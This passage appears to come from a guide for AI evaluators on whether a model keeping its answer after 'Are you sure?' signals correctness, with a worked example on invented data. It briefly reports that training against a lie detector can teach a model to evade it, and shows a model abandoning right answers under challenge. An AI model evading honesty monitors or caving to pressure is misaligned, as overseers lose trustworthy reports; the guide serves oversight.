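7. **Keep the results out of training.** Rewarding firmness makes persistence worthless as evidence. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behavior.
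8. **Measure again after every update.** A product's model can change without warning, as ChatGPT's did in April 2025.

If the overseer only wants to know which of two answers is better, showing the model both side by side may work better than challenging it.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions with known answers, and it gets 140 right. The evaluator then challenges every answer with "Are you sure?" and lets the model reply in full. The results are invented:

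| | Right at first | Wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers challenged | 140 | 60 |
| Kept | 119 (85%) | 33 (55%) |
| Replaced with the right answer | n/a | 18 (30%) |
| Replaced with a wrong answer | 21 (15%) | 9 (15%) |

When challenged, the model abandons 15% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. It keeps 85% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, so it is 1.55 times as likely to persist when it is right (the likelihood ratio). Of the 152 answers it keeps, 119 (78%) are right.

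Another 200 questions would give a somewhat different ratio. To see how different, let R and W be the numbers of right and wrong answers, and let a and b be the shares of each that persisted. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

√[(1 − a) / (aR) + (1 − b) / (bW)]

The standard error of the log likelihood ratio is 0.122 here. Multiplying it by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 2.0 for the ratio. Persistence is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but it could raise the chance from 70% to anywhere from 74% to 82%. With a quarter as many questions and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.96 to 2.5, and the evaluator couldn't rule out that persistence meant nothing.

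Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 wrong answers. If the evaluator chose harder questions, so that the model got 100 right and 100 wrong, and the model kept the same share of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones when challenged, the interval would narrow to about 1.3 to 1.9. The evaluator would then have to estimate the base rate separately, using the kind of questions people actually ask. Harder questions might also change how often the model keeps its answers, so they shouldn't be much harder than the real ones.

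A ratio above 1 isn't enough to decide what to do with the answers the model abandoned. When challenged, it abandoned 27 wrong answers and 21 right ones, so an overseer who rejected all 48 would make 146 correct verdicts, compared with 140 for one who accepted every answer. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. It would be safer to check those 48 answers before rejecting any of them.

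The evaluator should stop using persistence as a cue if the ratio's confidence interval includes 1. Suppose the developer updates the model, and on the same questions it again gets 140 right but now keeps 136 of those answers, along with 54 of its 60 wrong ones. The model looks much steadier, but the ratio has fallen to 1.08, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.18. Until a larger test shows otherwise, the overseer should treat an answer the model keeps after being asked "Are you sure?" as no more likely to be right than it was before the question.

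Persistence can be real evidence that an answer is right and still be too weak to justify accepting it. An overseer who wants to be 90% sure before accepting an answer unchecked needs odds of 9 to 1, and the base rate of 70% gives odds of only 7 to 3. Persistence would need a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 to make up the difference. The original model's ratio was probably no higher than 2, so for that decision the overseer should ignore its persistence and check the answer.
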